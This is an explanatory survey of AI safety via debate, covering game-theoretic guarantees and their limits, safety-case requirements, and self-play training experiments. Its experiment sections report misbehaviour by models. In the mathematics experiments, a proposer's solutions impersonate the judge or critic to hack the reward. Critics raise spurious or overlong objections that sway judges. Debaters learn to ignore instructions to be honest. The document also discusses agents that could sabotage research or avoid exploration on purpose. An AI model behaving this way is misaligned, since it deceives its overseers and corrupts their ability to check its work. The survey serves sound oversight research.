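The equilibrium also lacks other desirable properties. When there is a Condorcet winner, it ignores the size of the majority, so in the example above the 49% who prefer B to A never see B. A policy meant to reflect the range of people's preferences would give both. The equilibrium can also reduce a response's share when that response improves. In the game with three responses, suppose $c$ comes to beat $b$ every time instead of 90% of the time, and nothing else changes. The margin between $b$ and $c$ rises from 0.4 to 0.5, which raises the share of $a$ to 42% and lowers that of $c$ from 36% to 33%.

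## Does the winning strategy in a debate tell the truth?

Telling the truth is the winning strategy only if the judge and the rules make it so, and the zero-sum structure alone cannot ensure that. The judge picks exactly one of the two debaters as the winner, so their win probabilities add to 1. If the debate has a limited length, the minimax theorem applies and the game has a value, which is one half when a coin toss decides who speaks first.

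The guarantees of a zero-sum game don't ensure that its equilibrium strategy is honest. If the judge always picked the debater with the longer closing statement, debate would still be a zero-sum game with a value of one half, but the equilibrium strategy would be to make the closing statement as long as possible. An honest equilibrium depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. They also describe how training could be unstable even around an honest equilibrium, because debaters that learn to be honest could stop encountering lies, forget how to answer them, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

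### Honesty can lose before a careful judge

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a model in which the zero-sum structure holds and the honest answer still loses. Two debaters know every fact about the world. Each gives an answer between 0 and 1, and they then take turns revealing facts, $N$ each. They cannot lie about these facts. The judge starts with accurate prior probabilities, updates them correctly on each fact, and ends with a belief $b$. If the answers were $a_1$ and $a_2$, the first debater earns

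$$|b - a_2| - |b - a_1|$$

and the other debater earns the negative of this, so the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's belief wins.

Suppose a panel has three switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and the question is whether an odd number of them are on. Each debater may reveal two facts. Until the judge has seen all three switches, the probability of yes is one half, because the last switch decides the answer. A debater who knows that the answer is yes can show only two switches, and the opponent can use both turns to reveal irrelevant facts. The judge's belief then stays at one half, so a debater who truthfully answers 1, for yes, loses half a point to one who answers 0.5. The only optimal answer is 0.5, which is always wrong because the true answer is either 0 or 1.

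Questions can also favour one side. Suppose a claim is true only if three conditions all hold, each has a prior probability of 1%, and all three do hold. The honest debater has to establish all three, but the opponent doesn't have to establish anything. If the honest debater establishes two and the opponent again changes the subject, the judge ends up giving the true claim a probability of 1%.

The judge in this model ignores why a debater chose to reveal a fact. A shrewder judge might wonder why nobody who doubted the third condition mentioned it. But the judge's main limitation, shared by every human judge, is that it will only listen to so many turns. If one debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact, honesty becomes optimal. Debate also works well in this model when the facts are independent pieces of evidence. Each debater then presents the strongest evidence for its side,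 and the judge's error depends only on the difference between the evidence the two sides left out.

Kovařík and Carey suggest that developers test whether reversing the speaking order changes the payoffs a lot. If it does, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. Passing the test proves little, though, because in the example with three switches the order makes no difference and the optimal answer is still wrong.

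### Narrowing a dispute to one step

The case for debate depends on rules that let an honest debater expose a lie quickly. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules require her to split her count between the two halves of the range. The two counts must add up to 7, so at least one is wrong. Bob names a wrong one, and Alice must split that half the same way.

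| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 9 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 9 is prime. The judge checks that 9 = 3 × 3 and rules for Bob. The debate took four rounds for sixteen numbers and would take only 100 for $2^{100}$ numbers, which is too many for anyone to check one by one. The judge only has to add up Alice's counts and test a single number. If Alice gives the true count at every stage, Bob cannot win.

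Irving and colleagues generalize this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, $H$ can answer the problems in the class P. If one model supplies an answer with supporting evidence $x$ for $H$ to check, $H$ can answer the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. The answer to a question $q$ is then yes if some evidence convinces $H$, written $\exists x\, H(q,x)$.

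An opponent adds a second kind of quantifier. With one move each, the answer is yes if $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, meaning that Alice has an argument that survives every reply. Each further move adds another quantifier. When the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the formulas can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and no limit on time. PSPACE contains NP, is thought to be much larger, and includes counting primes and finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns.

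The theorem shows that for every problem in PSPACE, *some* polynomial-time judge makes optimal play give the right answer, but it doesn't show that a particular person is such a judge. Optimal play also requires both debaters to find the best move at every point, however much computation that takes. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know the true count for every range that Alice mentions. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

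### How much the judge has to read

Under the same assumption of unlimited debaters, the judge needs to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's work by the number of bits that the judge must inspect in the question and the transcript. They prove that a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, for a question of $n$ bits, is enough for every problem that efficient debate can decide. (Formally this is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with the help of a fixed reference table for each question length.)

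The proof uses cross-examination. After the debate, Alice writes out every step of the computation the judge would use to reach a verdict. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then checks Alice's value for that step against its two inputs. If the computation has $m$ steps, the judge reads $\log_2 m$ bits for the pointer and three more for the check.

If the answer to a million-bit question depends on every bit, the judge must make at least 20 queries, because fewer cannot reach them all. The upper bound depends on the length of the judge's computation, and is 23 queries for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit question takes only about 20 queries however complex the problem, which is too optimistic as a general figure, although even 43 is tiny. The larger difficulty is that Alice can write out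 the judge's computation only if she knows exactly how the judge works, and nobody has such a description of a human being.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a liar can exploit this. Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after it arose in experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains it with an example about factoring.

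Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number has factors, but finding them may be infeasible, and RSA encryption relies on this. Alice divides the possible factors up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one of her ten claims is false, but Bob cannot tell which, so if he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of being right. Alice then divides the range he chose into ten again. After six levels, the chance that Bob has chosen the range with the factor every time is one in a million.

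Both debaters know that Alice is lying, yet she wins almost every time. Lying is easier than refuting the lie here, so the central claim of Irving and colleagues fails. The game is still zero-sum, and it still has a value and an equilibrium if the debaters can use only strategies they can compute, but Alice has little reason to be honest at that equilibrium.

### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to require arguments that an honest opponent can check in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Alice writes out a complete argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob can work through the same steps and point to the first error, and the person judges only that step.

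For a computation that takes $T$ steps and $S$ units of memory, the honest debater's work grows as $T\log T$ and the judge's as $S\log T$. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the approach to people whose verdicts on the same question can vary, as long as the conclusion does not depend on small differences in their probabilities of saying yes.

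These proofs treat human judgment as a black box, which the debaters and the judge can consult but not inspect. Some of the best-known theorems about checking a single powerful machine fail under this restriction, because they depend on knowing the exact code of the check. Having two machines compete makes efficient checking possible again. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) cites the view of researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute that a result of this kind is relevant to AI safety only if it holds for any black box.

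The drawback is the length of the argument. If each claim rests on ten others and the argument is six levels deep, Alice has to write out a million basic statements. The original form of debate was attractive because the debaters could explore one path through such an argument without writing out the rest.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, first proposed in 2025, still follows a single path through the argument. The paper's July 2026 version corrects an error in the original preprint's main theorem. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice picks a subclaim to continue with and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this for $d$ levels, and a person judges the last claim.

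The payoffs reward Alice for finding errors in Bob's probabilities. If she says "too low", she earns the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false) minus his probability. If she says "too high", she earns his probability minus the outcome, and "about right" earns nothing. Bob's payoff is the negative of hers. At the last level, the outcome is the human verdict. At earlier levels, it is a random draw based on Bob's own probabilities for the next subclaims, so Alice gains if he contradicts himself. Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.9, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply 0.7. By saying "too high", Alice earns 0.2 on average, before a scaling factor that makes later levels count for more. She also gets a small opening reward if her answer to the original question matches a random draw from Bob's estimate of it.

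This removes the advantage of the factoring trick. Bob gives each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. Suppose the range Alice picks goes straight to the judge, and she can only guess. If she says "too high", she gains 0.9 one time in ten and loses 0.1 nine times in ten, which averages to zero. Saying "too low" also averages to zero. Bob has also put the chance that the number is prime near zero, so she almost always misses the opening reward.

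In general, Bob needs probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can find them with a low-regret learning method. His computation grows as $q\,2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per level. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 10 billion for ten, so each step of the argument can have only a few subclaims.

The proof also assumes that an honest Alice has a stable argument, one that still holds when Bob is slightly unsure of each part. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Suppose a claim about a drug is true if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. The majority is lost if a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong. If that quarter is random, each supporting study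 has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so $\rho = 4$. If the claim is instead true only if all of 100 studies are right, one random error is enough. Each study then has a 1% chance of being wrong, so $\rho = 100$. An honest Alice who has only unstable arguments may lose, which makes the protocol less useful but does not make it reward false answers.

The main theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, here Alice, commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. Suppose that Alice can answer every subclaim she uses and that her arguments are stable, where each condition holds on all but a fraction $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions. Then in every approximate equilibrium with an error smaller than that fraction, she answers correctly with probability above $1 - 5\varepsilon$.

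These conditions are demanding. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\rho = 4$ and five levels, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers. But $\rho^{d+1}$ is 4,096, so each condition may fail on at most one question in about 410,000, and training has to come within 0.0000024 of equilibrium on a scale where the largest single reward is 1. Alice's strategy must also be fixed before Bob's, because the proof constructs Bob's reply by running her strategy many times. The proof gives a winning Bob for each dishonest Alice, but no single Bob who beats them all. The theorem therefore does not cover self-play, where both strategies change together.

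### Penalizing fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the dependence on Alice's strategy. In its protocol, Alice states an answer for every subclaim. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers, using a measure equivalent to $\rho$. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

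In the drug example, Bob picks at random one of the studies that Alice lists as supporting the claim. If most studies do not support it, at least a quarter of her listings must be false, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one. Over $d$ levels, he catches a lie with a probability of at least $\rho^{-d}$. Bob does not need to know which subclaims are false, so the same strategy works against every liar and on every individual question. Honesty is also always a winning strategy for Alice if she has a stable argument whose parts she can answer.

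With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, however, a single debate may have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie. Catching it with 95% probability would then take about 3,070 debates. This is far fewer than the 9.5 billion final claims in an argument with 99 subclaims at each level, but a model trained on single debates would lose very little by lying. Prover-estimator debate has a similar weakness, because the guaranteed reward for an honest Alice also shrinks by a factor of $\rho$ with each level.

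Li, Xun and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgment is a black box and the final claims are all different. Any such protocol needs on the order of $\rho^d$ human judgments. For the argument about factors, with ten ranges at each of six levels, $\rho$ is 10 and $\rho^d$ is a million, which is also the number of final claims. Debate can't make that argument practical to check, so an honest Alice would need a different kind of proof that a number is prime.

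### Learning from a judge who makes mistakes

All these protocols guarantee that a good strategy exists, but training still has to find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who do not know in advance how the judge decides. In each round they get a question, propose an answer, debate it and see the verdict, but they are never told the true answer.

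In one example from Lechner and colleagues, the same yes-or-no question comes up every round, and the proposer can use either of two arguments. With the sound argument, the judge reaches the correct answer whatever the responder says. With the unsound one, the judge adopts whichever answer the responder supports. If the responder always gives the same answer as the proposer, a proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument (a one in four chance) wins every round and never changes. This responder is as good as any other when judged by worst-case losses, because every responder loses to a proposer with the right answer and the sound argument. They suggest judging the responder by regret instead, which counts only the losses it could have avoided. A responder with no regret always disagrees, and the proposer then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

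Competition is not always the best way to learn, even when the debaters have low regret. In another example, opposed debaters who minimize their worst-case regret can answer wrongly in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's rule make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues built these examples to make competition do badly, so they show only that it can be a poor way to learn.

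Their results on judge errors are more worrying for a developer. Let $d$ now stand for the number of mistakes that the best learner makes when every verdict is right. For every $d$, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem in which $k$ wrong verdicts force any learner to make mistakes in proportion to $kd$. If $d$ is 10, 100 wrong verdicts can cause on the order of 1,000 wrong answers. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels themselves, the number of mistakes can stay close to the number of wrong labels. Debaters do worse because a verdict is only indirect evidence about the truth. A randomized strategy for cooperating debaters limits the damage to at most $16kd$ mistakes on average.

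*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a setting where a person questions a single model. It accounts for human error by making its guarantees depend on limits on two rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. This makes the assumption about people explicit, but someone still has to measure both rates for each application.

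### What a safety case needs besides an equilibrium

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their setting is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The argument makes four claims:

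1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low once the agent is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The theory of debate mainly supports the second claim. The first needs what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee, evidence that the agent has not missed strategies that would have earned much more. An agent might miss them by accident or avoid them deliberately so that training does not reinforce them. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably close to her best play. The Go program KataGo failed such a test. Buhl and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to get robust exploration guarantees, and that a strong safety case of this kind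 is not currently possible.

The second claim also needs good human input. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, but worry about systematic ones. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict at random in 10% of debates. An honest argument that should win then wins 90% of the time, and honesty is still the best strategy. If the judge instead has a bias that makes a certain lie win every debate on 10% of questions, training will teach the agent to tell that lie on those questions. The results of Lechner and colleagues suggest that even scattered errors may do more harm than this example implies.

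Recursive debate has another weakness when people judge only the final claims. A debater could use the same word in different senses in two subclaims, so that each subclaim is true but the argument as a whole is invalid. Cross-examination can prevent this, but prover-estimator debate does not.

The third claim depends on continued training, because an equilibrium on the training questions does not guarantee good behaviour on new ones. Buhl and colleagues propose debating every answer and action while the agent is in use, and regularly retraining it on the verdicts. This limits the damage only if a few bad actions between updates cannot cause a disaster, so they place the agent in an offline data centre that developers reset after each run. Its final report must pass several separate debates before anyone uses it. A false report with an independent 10% chance of passing each debate would pass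 five in a row once in 100,000 attempts, but the extra debates would hardly help if it passed because of a bias that all the judges shared.

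## What happens when debaters are trained against each other?

Debaters that train against each other usually learn to win more often, but this does not always make the judge or the answers more accurate. In most debate experiments, researchers prompt existing models to argue, without self-play, and check whether the transcript helps a judge. Only a few experiments optimize the debaters, and their results differ on what improves.

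Self-play could raise three quantities: the win rate, which training directly maximizes; the judge's accuracy, which is how often the verdict matches the truth; and the accuracy of the proposed answers. The last matters most to a developer who plans to deploy the model without the debate.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and the judge accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The model's win rate is 70% and the judge's accuracy is 80%. If training makes the model more persuasive but no more knowledgeable, the judge might accept 68 right answers and 28 wrong ones. The win rate rises to 96% and the judge's accuracy falls to 70%, but the answers are no better. Gaining reward without doing the task better is called reward hacking.

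### Debates about something the judge cannot see

Irving and colleagues ran an early debate experiment in 2018 with handwritten digits from MNIST. Both debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater named the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits looked more likely. Given six random non-black pixels instead of a debate, the judge identified 59.4% of digits. With debate, the honest side won on 88.9% of images, even though the liar was credited with a win if any of the nine possible false digits succeeded.

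Neither debater learned anything in this experiment. Each chose its pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, trying 10,000 continuations per move and scoring each one with the judge's network. The result shows what strong play can do against a known judge, but not whether training would produce such play. Two rules also helped the honest side: neither debater could lie about a pixel, and the liar had to name a digit in advance. Without the second rule, the honest side's win rate fell to 74.4%.

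An Anthropic project in 2023 trained language models to debate by self-play but found no significant gain in the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first to report a significant gain. Its models debated multiple-choice questions about short stories, taken from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted from it. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one.

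The debaters were copies of Llama3-8B, a small open model, first trained on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts. In self-play, the model wrote two speeches at each turn, and a variant of DPO trained it towards the one that left the judge more confident in the side it was arguing. After two iterations, the model's win rate against the average checkpoint rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training could not change the accuracy of the proposed answers, because the experimenters assigned the sides.

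Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. The assigned answer is right half the time. Training made the consultant more persuasive too, raising its win rate from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

They also tested two stronger versions of this baseline to find out where debate's advantage came from:

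| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy, averaged over checkpoints |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposed consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two opposed consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The judge was nine points more accurate after a debate than after hearing one consultant. Seven of those points come from hearing both sides, even when neither side has seen the other's case, so refutation can account for at most two. The judge was also just as accurate after one-round debates, in which debaters can't reply to each other. These results fit poorly with the original argument for debate, which relies on one debater exposing the other's lies.

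However, having an opponent seemed to improve what the models learned. By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start, while the consultants quoted 70% fewer, although that decline was barely significant. The debaters' win rates also correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with their win rates under a different judge, GPT-4o. The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

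### Training on mathematics with a weaker judge

In mathematics, the judge can see the whole problem but may be unable to solve it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the held-out problems on its own, and its weights were kept fixed during training.

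One model played both roles, writing a solution as Alice and a short critique as Bob. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. In the baseline, the judge read Alice's solution without a critique. The answer key served only to measure accuracy, except in a separate run where it supplied the reward, as an approximate upper limit.

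Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. With the judge alone, Alice's reward kept rising after the peak while the accuracy of her answers and the reliability of the judge's verdicts fell. With debate, accuracy and reliability stayed stable for much longer. This stability matters more than the small gain of two points in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

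In the baseline, Alice's exploits were crude, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Alice did not develop these exploits when she faced Bob, though she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

The comparison is slightly uneven. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. They give both as reasons why debate took longer to peak, and both may also have delayed the hacking.

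This setup nearly meets two conditions of the self-play guarantees. The judge is frozen, so the payoffs are fixed, and the two players' shares of the votes add to 1. However, penalties for overlong or badly formatted responses fall on one player only, so the total payoff is not quite constant. Low regret is harder to establish. Kenton and colleagues tested each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Alice improved for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%, after which neither made consistent progress. They saw no clear cycling, but comparing only nearby versions could miss a slow cycle. A plateau also doesn't show that no better strategy exists. Freezing Alice and training a new Bob against her, as Buhl and colleagues propose, would be a stronger test.

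In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of critiques, Bob wrote longer and longer ones and soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for detail. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper that accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave Bob little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless something restrains the players.

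Both debaters learned to ignore instructions that conflicted with their rewards. In one prompt, the researchers told Bob to be honest, confirming correct solutions and objecting only to real flaws. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, since conceding earned him no reward. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she still reached about the same peak accuracy as usual.

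Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. At deployment they would keep only Alice's first answer, so in their view the judge's accuracy and Bob's honesty matter only insofar as they improve Alice's answers.

### Better answers from a worse judge

Alice's answers can improve even while the judge gets worse. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment in which another group trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The proposed solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to raise spurious objections that made the judge reject correct solutions.

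These results are compatible because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose 80% of solutions are right, and the critic has become so persuasive that the judge accepts only 10% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are then correct less than 28% of the time. But a right solution still earns five times as much reward as a wrong one on average, so training continues to favour right solutions. This stops if the critic can get right and wrong solutions rejected equally often, because both then earn the same reward on average.

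Kenton and colleagues suggest that the other group's model had too little left to learn. It could already solve most of the problems, so that group held it back by limiting the length of its reasoning. But the two experiments' results differ less than their main findings suggest, since Kenton and colleagues also saw the critic overpower the judge until they limited its critiques.

### Does the critic need to learn?

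The case for self-play depends on improving the critic as well as having one. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment tested these two effects separately, using best-of-N selection in place of training because it takes less compute. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was correct. For each of 28 questions, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each.

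Selecting the best of $n$ random draws from a pool of $N$ solutions shifts probability towards those the judge prefers. A solution that ranks $k$-th from the bottom is selected with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being selected instead of 2%. The same formula with the ranking reversed selects the critiques that hurt Alice most. The researchers could therefore strengthen either player without changing the other.

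On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, selecting solutions for the judge's approval alone raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding an unoptimized critique removed this effect. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Adding a rebuttal by the proposer helped further on both sets but reduced accuracy on formal proofs in the Lean language. Selecting the strongest critiques barely changed accuracy on any of the three sets.

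Arcadia Alignment calls this last result inconclusive, because the estimates became noisier as selection got stronger. The optimization was also mild, since best-of-ten selection moves a policy by a KL divergence of at most $\ln 10 - 0.9$, or about 1.4 nats, and can only choose among responses that the original model already writes.

Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about frozen critics. In their preliminary runs, debate with a critic that did not learn was no better than the judge alone. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can find a trick that works on many questions, whereas best-of-N selection treats each question separately. When they trained on only a fifth of their problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill. A frozen critic may be enough for solutions the original model would write, but not for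 solutions from a proposer that has learned such tricks.

### A prover that hardly learned

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used QuALITY questions to train language models to play prover-estimator debate, where the estimator assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims. They mainly used a model with 1 billion parameters, but also tried models with 3 and 8 billion. Larger models judged the final subclaim.

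Guan and Hou's measurements suggest that the prover barely learned. This is a simpler interpretation than their own, which is that the agents settled on degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or convey no information. The prover's KL divergence from the starting policy stayed almost flat, and its average reward stayed near or below zero. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% with no upward trend. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near one half.

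The design left the prover little chance to learn, since the main experiment updated it only every fifth iteration, at most 20 times in 100 iterations. The estimator trained directly on the larger models' verdicts to improve its probabilities, rather than on the zero-sum payoff in the theory. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but they also list small models and shallow debates among their limitations. The experiment shows that incentives don't help when the players can't do the basic task, but it leaves open what strategies capable players would learn.

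### What the judge can use

A critic can only help if the judge can tell good objections from bad ones. Kenton and colleagues tested this by giving the critic, Bob, access to the truth during training. When rewarded for classifying frozen solutions as right or wrong, Bob learned to do so reasonably well. When rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, Bob improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge changed its verdict too rarely or gave verdicts that were too noisy.

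In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps, using debaters with no debate training. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. Their baseline was open consultancy, in which the consultant defends its own answer instead of an assigned one. This baseline is harder for debate to beat, because the consultant never has to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong.

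The table shows how much the judge's score changes when a critic joins the consultant. The score is macro-F1, which weights performance on right and wrong answers equally, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
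| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

In the three pairings with a gain, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the arguments instead of checking them. Independent checking was part of 67–82% of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts in consultancy, but only 16–31% in debate. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

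Human judges may respond to debate differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the accuracy of a separate group that questioned a single consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower, but it finished nine points higher.

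The results for AI judges were more mixed than the title suggests. Without any instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this was not quite significant, and the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models were far more accurate than the people both before and after the debate. So although debate corrected people's beliefs more, the experiment doesn't show that people are better judges.

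People are also open to manipulation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. But training debaters to win also selects for whatever sways the judge, much as the researchers' filtering did.

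### Why the results disagree

The experiments that optimized debaters differ in which of the three quantities rose:

| Experiment | How the debaters improved | Win rate | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of proposed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, digits | Tree search, no training | Same as the judge's accuracy | Rose from 59.4% to 88.9% | Sides assigned |
| Arnesen and colleagues, stories | Two iterations of a DPO variant | Rose from 31% to 67% | Rose 4 points | Sides assigned |
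| Kenton and colleagues, mathematics | Reinforcement learning | Both players improved, then levelled off | Held up much longer than without a critic | Rose to 74.7% and stayed near it |
| Concurrent experiment, easier mathematics | Reinforcement learning | Rose for the critic | Fell | Rose |
| Arcadia Alignment, code, puzzles and proofs | Best-of-N selection | Rose for the proposer | Not the main measure | Usually rose with a critic; optimizing the critic added little |
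| Guan and Hou, stories | Reinforcement learning for the prover only | No clear gain | Estimator stayed near 60% | No figure given |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the judge lacks. In the experiments with digits and in those of Arnesen and colleagues, the judge lacks information, and the debaters can supply pieces of it that are guaranteed to be genuine. Revealing more evidence can therefore help a debater win. In mathematics, the judge has all the information but may not be able to follow the reasoning. A confident false objection can then look much like a true one, so a debater can more easily win without informing the judge.

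The strength of the judge also affects how many turns are useful. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, letting Alice answer Bob's critique kept the judge more reliable and the answers more accurate, but the extra turn gave no advantage with the standard judge. Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals added nothing, but they measured only verdicts on finished answers, where a rebuttal can't affect what the debaters learn.

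The players' roles matter too. When both sides make the same kind of speech, as in the debates about stories, a trick that works equally well for both should give neither much of an advantage. But a critic that always speaks after the proposer can adapt its attack to a solution that is already fixed, and the proposer has no matching advantage to offset this.

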